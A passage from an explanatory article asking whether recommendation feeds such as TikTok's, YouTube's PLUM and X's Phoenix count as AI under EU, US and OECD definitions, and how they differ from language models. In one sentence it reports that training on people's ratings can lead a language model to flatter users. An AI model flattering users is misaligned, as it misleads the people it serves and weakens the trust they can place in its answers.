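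Under *Recital 12*, part of the Act's preamble, autonomy means "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Commission considers a system autonomous enough if it produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. TikTok's staff write rules and set weights, but they don't pick the next video for a particular viewer. Passing this test proves little, though, because conventional software can pass it too, as Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) point out in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*

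Under the Act, an AI system "may" be adaptive but does not have to be. The Commission understands adaptiveness as self-learning that can lead a system to give different results for the same inputs. A feed can change without this kind of learning. If a viewer likes three gardening videos and then sees more gardening, a model with frozen parameters could be responding to the updated viewing history, which is an input. Online training can look the same to the viewer, but it changes the parameters themselves, so an identical history could lead to different videos an hour later. Only this second case is adaptiveness in the Commission's sense. The OECD gives recommenders that adapt to individual preferences as an example of adaptive AI without distinguishing between the two cases. The published evidence of online training comes from other ByteDance products, but TikTok's feed would not need online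 training to qualify as AI.

The objectives of an AI system can be explicit, such as a cost function that developers want to optimise. Developers train a ranking model to reduce a measure of prediction error, so the feed has an explicit objective. The Commission distinguishes such internal objectives from the company's intended purpose for the system. The "user value" and "platform value" in TikTok's leaked guide are closer to purposes, because the network itself is trained only to reduce error.

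Inference is the element that most distinguishes AI from other software. Under Recital 12, it includes obtaining outputs and deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to building the system, and it accepts machine learning as a technique that enables inference. In supervised learning, one type of machine learning, a model learns from labelled examples. The Commission's example is a spam filter trained on emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. Douyin's rankers also learn this way, except that viewers supply the labels by finishing a video or swiping it away.

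Paragraph 37 of the guidelines comes closer to naming feeds. It says that developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, to "optimise personalised content recommendations in search engines". That example covers search engines rather than feeds, and the ByteDance papers on ranking describe training on labelled records, which is supervised learning. TikTok's feed qualifies on that basis, whether or not the company also uses reinforcement learning.

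The feed produces two kinds of output on the Act's list, since the ranker makes predictions and the system turns them into recommendations. According to paragraph 57, software without AI can also recommend things, but AI-based recommenders can draw on large-scale data, respond to behaviour in real time and personalise heavily, whereas the others rely on "static, rule-based mechanisms and limited data". TikTok clearly fits the description of an AI-based recommender. Under the same paragraph, recommendations become decisions if a system applies them automatically. TikTok starts playing one video instead of offering a menu, so its output is arguably a decision, which would also qualify.

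The last element is influence on a physical or virtual environment. The Commission includes digital spaces, so choosing what appears on a screen is enough. Douyin's newer ranker also increased the time people spent in the app by about 1%, which is evidence of an effect on them.

TikTok's feed is an AI system under Article 3(1) even though some of its rules are handwritten, such as the one that excludes posts by users under 16. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", but TikTok's rules work alongside trained models. The recital also allows an AI system to be a component of a larger product. This classification does not settle which duties apply, and the Commission expects the Act to impose none on the vast majority of AI systems.

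### From a chronological feed to a deep ranker

Simpler recommenders are harder to classify. Poretschkin and Naeven designed a scale for credit scoring that is useful for classifying them. It measures how far data, rather than people, determine how a system turns inputs into outputs. At level 0, people specify everything. At level 1, the numbers in a fixed formula come from data. At level 2, choices among alternatives that people prepared, such as which inputs to use, also come from data. At level 3, the structure itself comes from data, as when an algorithm grows a decision tree. At level 4, the representation in which the system works also comes from data. Deep neural networks and large language models are at level 4.

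Seven kinds of feed, from the simplest to the most complex, come out like this under the four current definitions:

| Feed | Textbook | OECD 2023 | US | EU, with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Trivial agent | No | No | No |
| Most-liked list | Trivial agent | No | No | No |
| Handwritten points formula | Agent with little autonomy | Arguable | No | Probably not |
| Counts of items bought together | Borderline | Arguable | Arguable | Unclear |
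| Logistic regression | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Matrix factorisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Deep ranker with online training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A chronological feed sorts posts by publication time. The Commission gives sorting and filtering a database as an example of basic data processing, which is outside the EU definition. The feed also has no model, so it does not meet the American definition or the OECD's explanation of "infer". The textbook's concept of an agent can be stretched to cover the feed, but in the same way it can be stretched to cover a calculator.

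A most-liked list follows a fixed rule, "sort by number of likes". It looks more like TikTok's feed because its order depends on the behaviour of many people, but their likes don't change the rule. Fixed counts and averages are at level 0 on Poretschkin and Naeven's scale. Teaching slides from Stanford University (2020) group "Most Popular" and "Recent Uploads" under "simple aggregates", separate from recommendations tailored to individual users.

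A recommender can tailor feeds without learning, though. Suppose a programmer gives a post 3 points if the viewer follows its author and 2 if it has a hashtag the viewer has used, then subtracts 1 point for each day since it was posted. A two-day-old post by a followed author, without such a hashtag, scores 3 − 2 = 1. A new post by a stranger with a matching hashtag scores 2 and comes first. Viewers get different feeds, but people wrote the whole rule, so Recital 12 excludes it. The American definition also excludes it, because no automated analysis produced a model. The OECD's wording is looser and could cover it, because a formula is a kind of model and the OECD accepts rules supplied by people as part of a system's input.

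The EU definition also covers "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", and the Commission's examples include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, whose knowledge came entirely from human specialists. Handwritten knowledge can therefore be enough if the software reasons from it, for instance by chaining one rule to the next, though adding up three numbers hardly counts as reasoning. A film recommender with several hundred rules from critics and an inference engine like MYCIN's might qualify.

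Shops often recommend items that other customers bought together. If 200 of a shop's 1,000 customers bought a lamp, 100 bought a tent, and 60 bought both, then 60% of tent buyers bought a lamp, against 20% of all customers, so the shop shows lamps to people who are looking at tents. One can describe this method either as a table of counts, which would put it at level 0, or as association rule learning, in which a program searches the records for patterns such as "tent, therefore lamp" and keeps the strong ones. The Commission lists association rule learning among the techniques of machine learning, and Poretschkin and Naeven place rule learning at level 3. Software that searches freely for rules more plausibly counts as AI. It is unclear whether a plain lookup table of pairs meets the definitions.

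The cooking-video calculation near the start uses logistic regression, a level 1 method, and a feed could rank videos by the probability it produces. Logistic regression learns from data, so it satisfies the American statute and has some autonomy in the textbook's sense. It also fits the OECD's account of inference. The OECD describes a deep network as an algebraic expression with parameters, made up of additions, multiplications and "certain nonlinear operations", and logistic regression is a very small expression of the same sort. Its status is in dispute only in the EU.

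### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation became famous through the Netflix Prize, a contest in the late 2000s to improve the company's film recommendations. It starts from a grid with a row for each user and a column for each film. Most cells are empty because nobody has seen more than a small part of the catalogue, and the task is to fill them in. Here is a tiny grid with one missing rating:

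| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | ? |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The method assigns a number to each person and each film so that multiplying a person's number by a film's number reproduces the known ratings. If Ana gets 2, Ben gets 1, and the three films get 2, 1 and 2, the products match every known rating. For example, Ana's rating of the first film is 2 × 2 = 4, and Ben's is 1 × 2 = 2. Ana's predicted rating for the third film is 2 × 2 = 4.

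One number cannot capture anybody's taste, so real systems give each user *u* a list of numbers **p**<sub>u</sub> and each item *i* a list **q**<sub>i</sub>, and predict the rating by the dot product **p**<sub>u</sub> · **q**<sub>i</sub>. Training chooses the lists that make the sum of

(*r*<sub>ui</sub> − **p**<sub>u</sub> · **q**<sub>i</sub>)²

over all known ratings *r*<sub>ui</sub> as small as possible, usually with a penalty on large numbers so that the model does not merely memorise the data. A grid of a million users and 100,000 films has 100 billion cells. With 100 numbers for each user and film, the model has only 110 million parameters, so it can fit the data well only by finding patterns that many users share. Nobody tells it what the patterns are.

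These lists are embeddings, and the two-tower model that Douyin uses for retrieval developed from matrix factorisation. Matrix factorisation looks up each embedding in a table, whereas a tower can compute it from many facts about the user or the video.

The method is hard to place on the scale. Principal component analysis, a related method that compresses a table into a few dimensions, is at level 1 if a person fixes the number of dimensions. But at level 4 the features become "learned objects", which describes embeddings fairly well. The choice between these levels matters less for whether the method counts as AI under the EU definition, because the Commission lists dimensionality reduction, which includes both methods, among machine learning techniques. The main doubt about whether it counts comes from the Commission's exclusions.

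A deep ranker with online training has learned parameters and embeddings, and it keeps changing while in use. It meets every definition, including the optional parts. On Poretschkin and Naeven's scale, it is at the top level, along with language models.

### The Commission's exclusions

Paragraphs 40 to 51 of the guidelines describe systems that are not AI. They cover tools for improving mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics and simple prediction systems. The European Commission writes that some of these systems can infer "in a narrow manner" but have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output.

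The dispute over whether logistic regression counts as AI began before the EU AI Act became law. Poretschkin and Naeven recount that the first draft had an annex listing the methods that counted as AI, which included statistical and optimisation methods as well as machine learning. Critics said this would cover a lot of ordinary software. A later draft described the methods in its recitals instead, and named logistic regression there as a machine-learning technique. The final text has no such list, and industry representatives told the Commission they doubted whether logistic regression should count.

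Paragraph 42 is unclear about whether regression counts as AI. It excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This wording excludes software that makes regression faster but leaves the status of regression itself open. The next sentence, however, says that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, which suggests that regression itself is also excluded.

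The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, objected the day after the guidelines first appeared. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) makes three criticisms, and the passages it criticises remain in the July 2025 version. In one criticism, ICCL argues that paragraph 42 covers regression only as an aid to optimisation. It cites paragraph 45, which contrasts improving a system's computational performance with adjusting its "decision making models". A regression that helps decide who receives a welfare benefit is a decision-making model, so ICCL considers it AI.

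ICCL also finds a contradiction with Recital 12, under which the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". On that wording, a model that can infer has already gone beyond basic data processing, so the Commission cannot say that a model can infer but does not go beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin and Naeven noticed the same conflict and leave two readings open. Either regression is excluded and the threshold lies somewhere above level 1, or fitting parameters to data is already enough.

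ICCL's reading is more convincing. The Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, and lenders often score applicants with logistic regression. If the definition excluded logistic regression, the Act would not cover many of the systems this entry seems meant to cover. Still, neither ICCL nor the Commission can settle the question, and a company with a small regression-based recommender has some reason to argue that the recommender is exempt.

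ICCL's remaining criticism concerns the Commission's reasoning. According to paragraph 42, one sign that a system does only basic data processing is that it "has been used in consolidated manner for many years". ICCL calls this bizarre, and it is hard to disagree. On this criterion, a neural network could stop being AI after enough years of use, without any change to its code, which would make the AI effect part of regulatory guidance. The Commission also applies the criterion inconsistently, because it accepts expert systems for medical diagnosis, a technology from the 1970s, as AI. In its defence, it calls long use only an "indication", and people may well understand an old method's failures better than a new one's. That could justify lighter duties for old methods, but it does not show that they don't infer.

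Simplicity is a more natural reason than age to exclude a system. Paragraph 49 excludes systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically rely on machine learning. Taken literally, this makes a system's status depend on how well simpler methods do the same task. A deep network that forecast a shop's sales no better than an average of past sales would not be AI, but the same network would be AI at a shop with less regular customers, where it outperformed the average.

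The Commission's examples are easier to defend than its rule. A program that always predicts the historical average price gives the same answer whatever it receives, so it infers nothing from its input. Another example is a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. It uses its input, but a person chose the averaging, and the program learned no parameters from data. Both programs fall outside the definition for the same reason as the most-liked list, regardless of how well they perform.

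The exclusion of classical heuristics is hard to reconcile with the history of AI. The Commission's example is a chess program that evaluates positions without having learned from data and looks ahead by minimax, a search method that assumes each side will make its best move. Deep Blue worked largely this way. Russell and Norvig include chess among the subjects of AI, and two pages earlier the Commission itself lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques.

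An experiment by Poretschkin and Naeven shows why the choice of threshold matters. They built two credit scorecards from the same 150,000 records. For the first, an algorithm divided each input into ranges and an automatic procedure selected the inputs. For the second, they made these choices by hand with the help of statistics. Both scorecards used logistic regression to set the final points. They performed almost equally well, with an AUC of 85.2% for the automated scorecard and 85.0% for the manual one, and both methods produced the same ranges for one input, a count of late payments. Yet the automated scorecard is at level 3 and the manual one at level 1. If the threshold lies above level 1, the Act could cover the automated scorecard but not the manual one, and a lender could avoid the Act by having employees do by hand what software would have done.

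American guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI avoids this problem. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) interprets a different statutory definition from the one in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). The guidance excludes systems that follow only handwritten rules, but otherwise "no system should be considered too simple to qualify", however few parameters it has. This broad definition need not burden simple software, because the special safeguards apply only to "high-impact" uses. The AI Act also ties its duties to particular uses, so the Commission had less need to exclude simple methods than its guidelines suggest.

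### Whether a feed needs to understand anything

Someone could accept all of this and still say that a feed has no intelligence, only statistics. A ranking model represents viewers and videos as numbers and learns from them which viewers tend to finish which videos. It does this without understanding what bread is or why anyone would want to bake it.

Some definitions of AI support the objection that recommenders are not AI. Russell and Norvig collect eight definitions from other textbooks and sort them by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and whether they measure success against humans or an ideal of rationality. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1985 that the goal was "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense". Douyin's rankers don't appear to meet that definition, since nothing in their published designs suggests that they have minds.

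Definitions that compare a machine's behaviour with a human's give mixed results. Ray Kurzweil's, from 1990, covers machines that perform functions requiring intelligence when people perform them. A television scheduler needs some intelligence to choose an evening's viewing for strangers, so a recommendation feed qualifies. Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight wrote in 1991 that AI is the study of how to make computers do things at which people are, for the moment, better. No human staff could choose videos for millions of viewers within milliseconds, so recommendation no longer counts as AI by this standard, and neither does chess, which computers now play better than people.

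In the Turing test, a computer has to pass for a person in a written conversation, which no feed can do and chatbots are better suited to. Russell and Norvig name machine learning as one of several abilities a program would need for the test, and they treat each ability as a part of AI. A program can therefore belong to the field without being able to hold a conversation.

The OECD, American and EU definitions are based on what a system takes in, what it produces, and whether it infers the output from the input. They don't require the system to have a mind or understand anything. This makes them suitable for a law, because an inspector can find out from a company's records whether it trained a model on user behaviour, but there is no agreed test for whether the model understands a video. A viewer who loses sleep watching videos is also affected in the same way whether or not the model understands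 them.

The objection is awkward for people who reserve "AI" for chatbots, because it is disputed whether language models understand anything. Anyone who thinks they don't, and who makes understanding a condition of being AI, has to say that ChatGPT is not AI either. Someone could consistently hold that language models understand and feeds don't, with some justification, since a chatbot can explain how yeast works and a ranking model can't. But spam filters and programs that recognise objects in photographs can't explain yeast either, and the Commission gives both as examples of AI. Understanding may be a good reason to call one AI system more intelligent than another, but it would be an odd condition for belonging to a field that has included chess programs and expert systems for decades.

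The objection does contain a useful warning. Calling a feed AI describes how it works but gives no reason to think that it knows or cares about the person watching. In the experiments by Langer and colleagues, people were more inclined to see human traits in a system called "artificial intelligence" than in one described by most of the alternative terms.

### Where the line falls

The definitions agree best when the test is whether a machine learned any part of the feed's selection rule from data. By this test, TikTok's For You page is AI, and so is any other feed that ranks items with a trained model, whether that model is a deep network, a matrix factorisation or a logistic regression. A European court could still decide that a feed using logistic regression is not AI. Chronological feeds, most-liked lists and short handwritten formulas are not AI, even when they are personalised.

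Like the table of items bought together, a hand-tuned formula is a borderline case under this test. Suppose a company's staff double the weight on shares because viewers in an A/B test stayed longer with the doubled weight. They have fitted a parameter to data, but by hand, so the formula is still handwritten. If software ran the tests and adjusted the weight itself, it would be learning, although viewers might see the same posts.

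Most large recommenders combine several methods. Poretschkin and Naeven classify a whole system by its most data-driven component. This rule is sensible for feeds too, because a trained ranker is still AI when it is combined with a few handwritten filters. But a single app can contain more than one feed. If one tab ranks posts with a trained model and another shows the latest posts from followed accounts, only the first feed is AI.

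## How recommenders differ from language models, and where they merge

Deep rankers and language models both learn their parameters from data by making predictions. They differ in what they predict, what they can produce and who sets their objectives. Some of these differences are now shrinking. YouTube finds candidate videos with a model adapted from a version of Gemini, Google's language model, and X ranks posts with a network whose design comes from the language model Grok-1.

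### Two loss functions

Training needs a number for how wrong a prediction was, which engineers call the loss. For a ranking model that predicts one action, such as finishing a video, the usual loss is

*L* = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the viewer took the action and 0 otherwise. One of the two terms is always zero. If the model predicted a finish with probability 0.622, the loss is −log 0.622 ≈ 0.47 when the viewer finishes the video and −log 0.378 ≈ 0.97 when the viewer doesn't. A model that predicts several actions adds up one such loss for each.

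A language model has to divide its probability among all the tokens in its vocabulary. For a text made up of the tokens *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the loss is

*L* = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log *P*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>t−1</sub>).

Suppose a recipe contains the phrase "leave the dough to rise". If the model assigned "rise" a probability of 0.6 given the words before it, that token adds −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51 to the loss. If the probability was only 0.1, it adds 2.30.

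Both formulas take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. They would be identical for a one-word text in a language with only two words, "finished" and "unfinished". The mathematics of training therefore gives little reason to put recommenders and language models in different categories.

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then train it on sample answers, on people's ratings of its answers (which can lead it to flatter users) and on automatic checks, such as whether a program it wrote passes its tests.

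### Data, vocabulary and output

A ranker learns from records of behavior, such as a certain user watching a certain video to the end at nine in the evening. Language models learn from websites, books and computer code, which describe a large part of what people know. Neither kind of training is a good substitute for the other, because a ranker has never processed a sentence and a language model, as released by its developer, has no record of what a platform's users watch. *PLUM* (He, Heldt et al., 2025) points to a persistent gap between such language models and dedicated recommenders, even on small public data sets.

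The vocabularies differ too. A language model typically has between a hundred thousand and a few hundred thousand tokens, which stay the same while the model is in use, whereas a recommender's users and items keep changing. The retrieval model that YouTube used before PLUM had embeddings for about ten million video IDs. Nearly all of its parameters were embeddings, and its neural network accounted for only 0.4%. It was still a transformer, the self-attention-based type of network that nearly all language models use.

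A ranker scores items that somebody else made. It can rank them poorly, but it cannot recommend a video that doesn't exist. A language model generates text token by token, so it can write a new paragraph or cite a book that doesn't exist.

Recommenders usually learn from new events faster than language models do. X trains its production ranker continuously on real-time data, according to *Phoenix*, its technical description of the model. Language model developers usually fix a model's parameters before release and bring out a new version some months later. Between versions, new information reaches the model only as text in its input, for example from a web search. A feed can respond to a craze that started this morning, while a chatbot without a search tool has no information about it.

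### Tasks and goals

A ranking model performs one task, while a language model can translate a letter, summarise a contract and explain a proof without any change to its parameters, because the user describes the task in the prompt.

By late 2026, language models also work as agents, carrying out tasks with the help of other software. The model writes a command, an ordinary program runs it and returns the result as text, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. Agents can do some programming jobs that would take a skilled person a whole day. SpaceXAI, the company that develops Grok, lists a coding agent among its public software projects. A feed is also an agent in the textbook sense, but it can only choose which items to show. A language model can do whatever its tools allow, which may include editing files and sending messages.

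TikTok sets its feed's goal through the weights in its scoring formula, which viewers cannot change. Chatbot users write the goal themselves and can replace it a minute later. They don't have full control, because the developer has trained the model to refuse some requests and usually adds standing instructions, like the ones SpaceXAI publishes for Grok.

Who sets the goal depends more on the product than on the model inside it. YouTube, for example, has built a language model into a product in which users never write a prompt.

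### Semantic IDs

Engineers at YouTube and Google DeepMind developed PLUM, a method for turning a language model into a recommender. Their first problem was that YouTube has billions of videos, far too many to give each one its own token in the model's vocabulary.

Ordinary IDs make the problem worse because they are arbitrary. Li, Salah and colleagues (2026) explain in *IDs That Mean Something* that a label such as film number 4200 carries no information about the film, so a model can't transfer what it has learned about similar films to a new one. PLUM instead represents each item with a semantic ID, a short sequence of tokens, and similar items get similar sequences.

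To make one, YouTube's software first turns data about the video, such as its text, images and sound, into a single vector. It then approximates that vector in steps, using a list of standard vectors, called a codebook, at each step. It picks the codebook vector closest to the one it is approximating, subtracts it, and repeats the process on the remainder with the next codebook.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the first codebook contains (1, 0) as entry 1 and (0, 1) as entry 2. The second contains (0, 0.5) as entry 1 and (0, −0.5) as entry 2. A video with the vector (0.9, 0.4) is closest to (1, 0) in the first codebook, and subtracting that entry leaves (−0.1, 0.4). The closest entry in the second codebook is (0, 0.5), so the video's semantic ID is 1, 1. Another video, with the vector (0.9, −0.4), gets the ID 1, 2. The two videos share their first token because they are broadly alike,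 and the second token separates them.

PLUM's first codebook has 2,048 entries, and each later one has half as many as the one before. Three codebooks would allow about 1.07 billion different IDs, and four would allow about 275 billion. Yet four codebooks have only 3,840 entries in total, a small addition to a language model's vocabulary.

PLUM gives similar IDs to videos with similar content and, through an extra loss, to videos that people often watch together. A lesson on sourdough and a review of cast-iron pots might therefore get similar IDs even if they look and sound quite different. When He and colleagues left this loss out of a simplified version of the model, the share of videos with an ID of their own fell from 96.7% to 91.8%. The model's first ten suggestions also included the video that a user went on to watch less often, 12.6% of the time instead of 14.4%.

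A recommender can use semantic IDs without being a language model. According to Li and colleagues, Google, Kuaishou and Meta also use them as input features for conventional rankers because the IDs help with new items.

### Training Gemini on watch histories

The version of PLUM that YouTube tested in live service started from a model in the Gemini 1.5 family. It has about 4.2 billion parameters but uses only about 900 million of them for any one token. The engineers added the semantic ID tokens to its vocabulary, then trained it further to predict the next token, using about 260 billion tokens. This stage is called continued pre-training.

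Half of the training examples were watch histories. Each listed the semantic IDs of the videos a person had watched, along with details such as the channel, how much of the video they watched and how long ago. The other half connected IDs with language by pairing a video's ID with its title, topics, description or a transcript of its speech. The model was still trained to predict the next token, but that token could now be part of a video's ID. After this stage the model could still write ordinary text.

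In the last stage, fine-tuning, the engineers trained the model for the recommendation task itself. The input describes the user, the user's recent viewing and the current situation. The correct answer is the semantic ID of a video that the user clicked. If the tokens of that ID are *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the loss is

*L* = −*r* Σ<sub>t</sub> log *P*(*s*<sub>t</sub> | user, history, *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>t−1</sub>).

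Suppose an ID has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The probability of the whole ID is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, and with *r* = 1 the loss is −log 0.06 ≈ 2.81.

The factor *r* is a reward that YouTube's engineers designed by hand to make some clicks count for more than others in training, much as TikTok decides what a share is worth. In practice, they pick training examples according to their reward and then treat the chosen examples equally, which takes less computation than multiplying by *r*. YouTube's software writes the prompt, so the viewer never instructs the language model.

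To make recommendations, the model generates several IDs at once by beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial sequences at each step. The software then looks up the video for each ID.

Some of the IDs don't belong to any video. He and colleagues call this hallucination, the usual term for when a chatbot makes things up, and report a rate under 5% after fine-tuning. The mistake matters less here than in a chatbot. A chatbot's invented book title can look real, but when the software looks up an invented ID, it finds nothing and can move on to the next candidate.

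### PLUM in service

YouTube uses PLUM, a language model, to find candidate long videos and Shorts (short vertical videos) to recommend in several parts of the site. PLUM was not the only source of candidates in the live tests. Other models still rank the candidates in later stages, and the PLUM paper mentions ranking only as a possible future use.

For the live tests, the engineers added PLUM's suggestions to YouTube's usual candidates. The comparison group got as many extra suggestions from the older retrieval model. With PLUM, the click-through rate for Shorts rose by 4.96%, the number of engaged users by 0.28%, and YouTube's measure of satisfaction by 0.39%. For long videos, click-through rose by 0.76%, engaged users by 0.07%, and satisfaction by 0.06%.

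PLUM also recommended a much wider range of videos than the older model. He and colleagues counted how many different videos made up 95% of what each model showed. PLUM's count was 13 times as high for Shorts and 2.6 times as high for long videos. Viewers watched a larger share of each long video PLUM recommended but spent 28% less time on it, which suggests that the model favoured shorter ones.

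It is natural to credit these results to everything Gemini had learned from text, but another experiment points elsewhere. The engineers trained four versions of the model. Two started from Gemini and two from random numbers, and one of each pair skipped the continued pre-training. The table shows how often the video that a user watched next was among each version's first ten suggestions:

| | Without continued pre-training | With continued pre-training |
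|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Start from Gemini | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Training on YouTube's own data helped more than starting from Gemini. Among versions trained on that data, starting from Gemini added only 0.01, so a network that had never been a general language model recommended videos almost as well as one that had. Text may still help with recommendation, because this continued pre-training included titles and transcripts, and even the version that started from random weights learned from them.

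Day to day, PLUM operates more like a recommender than a chatbot. It trains on about 250 million new examples every day, while the older model needs several billion. PLUM uses more computation per example, but its training takes less than 55% as much computation in total.

He and colleagues also describe OneRec, a system from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. It generates semantic IDs too, and Kuaishou improves it by reinforcement learning, with a second model that supplies the rewards. Most generative recommenders, including OneRec, are trained from scratch rather than built on a language model. "Generative" means only that such a system produces the ID of an existing video, one token at a time.

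### X's ranker and Grok

The social network X published the code of its For You feed in January 2026. X (2026) describes the ranker as a "Grok-based transformer" and says the transformer code comes from the open release of Grok-1, an early version of the language model behind the Grok chatbot.

X's feed works much like the ones at Douyin and TikTok. The software collects recent posts from accounts that the user follows and uses a two-tower model to find posts from other accounts. The ranker, called Phoenix, then receives embeddings for the user, the candidate posts and the posts in the user's history, along with what the user did with each post in that history. Self-attention lets the model combine information about the user and the history, and use both to score each candidate. The model doesn't allow attention between candidates, so a post's score doesn't depend on the other candidates,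 and X can store the score and reuse it.

Phoenix computes a probability for every type of action at the point where Grok-1 would compute one for every possible next token. The repository's overview lists 15, including liking, replying, reposting, blocking the author and reporting the post. As in TikTok's formula, the score is a weighted sum of these predictions, and actions such as blocking and reporting have negative weights.

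Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X kept the weights private until 13 August 2026, when it published a file with the values in use. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the new code, counts about sixty predictions. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234.

The blogger explains that the weights multiply the model's predictions for one particular viewer, and that the formula contains no count of the likes or reports a post has received. So the people who divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were wrong. Suppose the model predicts that a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying, a 0.1% chance of copying the link and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The four weighted terms add up to 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.0234 = 0.0966. Although the weight on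 reports is 468 times the weight on likes, the report term takes away less than half of what the like term adds, because this viewer is so unlikely to report the post.

X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. That may be true of the ranker's inputs, but people still chose the weights and the rules that adjust the score afterwards, such as one that multiplies it by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author. The published values may already be out of date, because Elon Musk, who controls X, announced two more changes to the recommendation system in October, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

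### Shared architecture, shared weights and shared purpose

Many reports have implied that Grok, the chatbot, picks the posts on X. The company's engineers made a narrower statement in January, quoted by SQ Magazine (2026), that the algorithm uses "the same transformer architecture as xAI's Grok model". The magazine's own summary described the system as "powered by Grok". A VentureBeat sentence repeated by PPC Land (2026) traced the feed's architecture to xAI's "Grok AI language model". On *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a page from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, an expert also calls the ranking model "Grok", although the same page says X probably uses a specialised model.

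A network's architecture is the plan for its calculation, including how many layers it has and how they connect. The network's parameters, also called weights, determine what it does. These are different from the weights in a scoring formula. Two networks with the same architecture but different parameters can do very different things, just as two spreadsheets with the same formulas can produce very different results from different figures.

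When the code first came out, nobody outside the company could check whether Phoenix also shared Grok's parameters, because the release included no trained model, as PPC Land pointed out. In May X added a small working version of Phoenix. The parameter file for its ranking transformer is 3 megabytes, enough for about 1.5 million numbers at two bytes each, which is too few for a useful chatbot. Its embedding tables take up 1.4 gigabytes, so they make up most of the model, as is typical of recommenders. The production version is larger, but *Phoenix* credits Grok-1 only with the architecture, says that X added its own input embeddings, and describes training on user engagement.

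Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, went through the May code and found that Phoenix also ranks posts without their text, using numbers derived from the IDs of users, posts and authors, along with past actions. Phoenix can predict who will reply to a question about yeast without having access to the words of the question. A separate service called Grox sorts posts into categories such as spam. Bessi infers from the code that Grok, the language model, supplies a list of current topics that Grox uses, so a language model probably does have a part in X's feed, though not as the ranker.

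The three relationships come apart in the systems described here:

| System | Architecture | Origin of the parameters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok chatbot | Transformer | Trained on text | Tasks that users describe |
| PLUM | Transformer | Gemini, then YouTube data | Finding candidate videos |
| OneRec | Encoder and decoder that generate IDs | Trained from scratch for recommendation | Recommending videos |
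| Phoenix | Transformer from Grok-1's code | Trained on engagement at X | Ranking posts |

A shared architecture is the weakest link between recommenders and language models. YouTube's older retrieval model was a transformer but not a chatbot, and RankMixer on Douyin does similar work to Phoenix without self-attention. Shared parameters are a closer link, because PLUM could still write text after its continued pre-training. Purpose matters most to users, and PLUM, OneRec and Phoenix belong together by that measure because they are all recommenders, while the Grok chatbot is not.

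PLUM is hard to classify for anyone who uses "AI" to mean only language models. It began as a language model and still predicts tokens, but in use it outputs a list of video IDs. If it counts as a language model, the part of YouTube's feed that retrieves videos is AI, but the part that ranks them may not be. If it doesn't count, a model can stop being AI because engineers trained it for a different task.

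### A ranker replaced overnight

Suppose a video platform replaced its conventional deep ranker with a language model trained to reproduce the same rankings, and the model did so exactly and just as fast. All users would get the same videos in the same order. The change would not affect how late a teenager stayed up watching, or help a musician whom the old ranker ignored find an audience.

If "AI" meant only language models, this feed would have become AI overnight, with no change in its effects. That definition depends on how one component is built, which can change without altering how the feed affects people. Anyone studying how feeds affect sleep or political opinions would therefore be wrong to look only at feeds that contain a language model.

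The example does not prove that the old ranker was AI. Suppose the platform had started with a long handwritten rule, then replaced it with a trained ranker that gave exactly the same results. If a feed counts as AI when a machine learned any part of its selection rule from data, that feed would also have become AI overnight, without any change for its viewers. Any definition based on how software works can have this result, and the OECD, American and EU definitions are all partly based on that. Poretschkin and Naeven's two credit scorecards, which performed almost equally well but stood two levels apart on their scale, are nearly a real case of this. The reasons for calling a trained ranker AI have to come from the definitions and the history of the field.

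Replacing a recommender with a language model could still matter. Real replacements change what people see, as PLUM's wider choice of Shorts shows. Even if two models gave the same results for every video available today, they might give different results for a new kind of video. If the language model read captions, creators would have a new way to manipulate the feed, by writing captions aimed at the model. The platform could also let viewers type in what they want to watch, which would give them some of the control over the goal that chatbot users have. Engineers and safety inspectors would therefore have good reason to ask about the switch even before viewers could notice it.

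## What people take "AI" to mean

People may use "AI" to mean only language models, even though that definition would classify feeds badly. Journalists often say that they do. Tech Brew (2025) wrote that people have often used "generative AI" interchangeably with "AI", and Damon Beres said much the same in the newsletter passage quoted earlier. Both are impressions, and the survey results are more mixed.

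### The first thing that comes to mind

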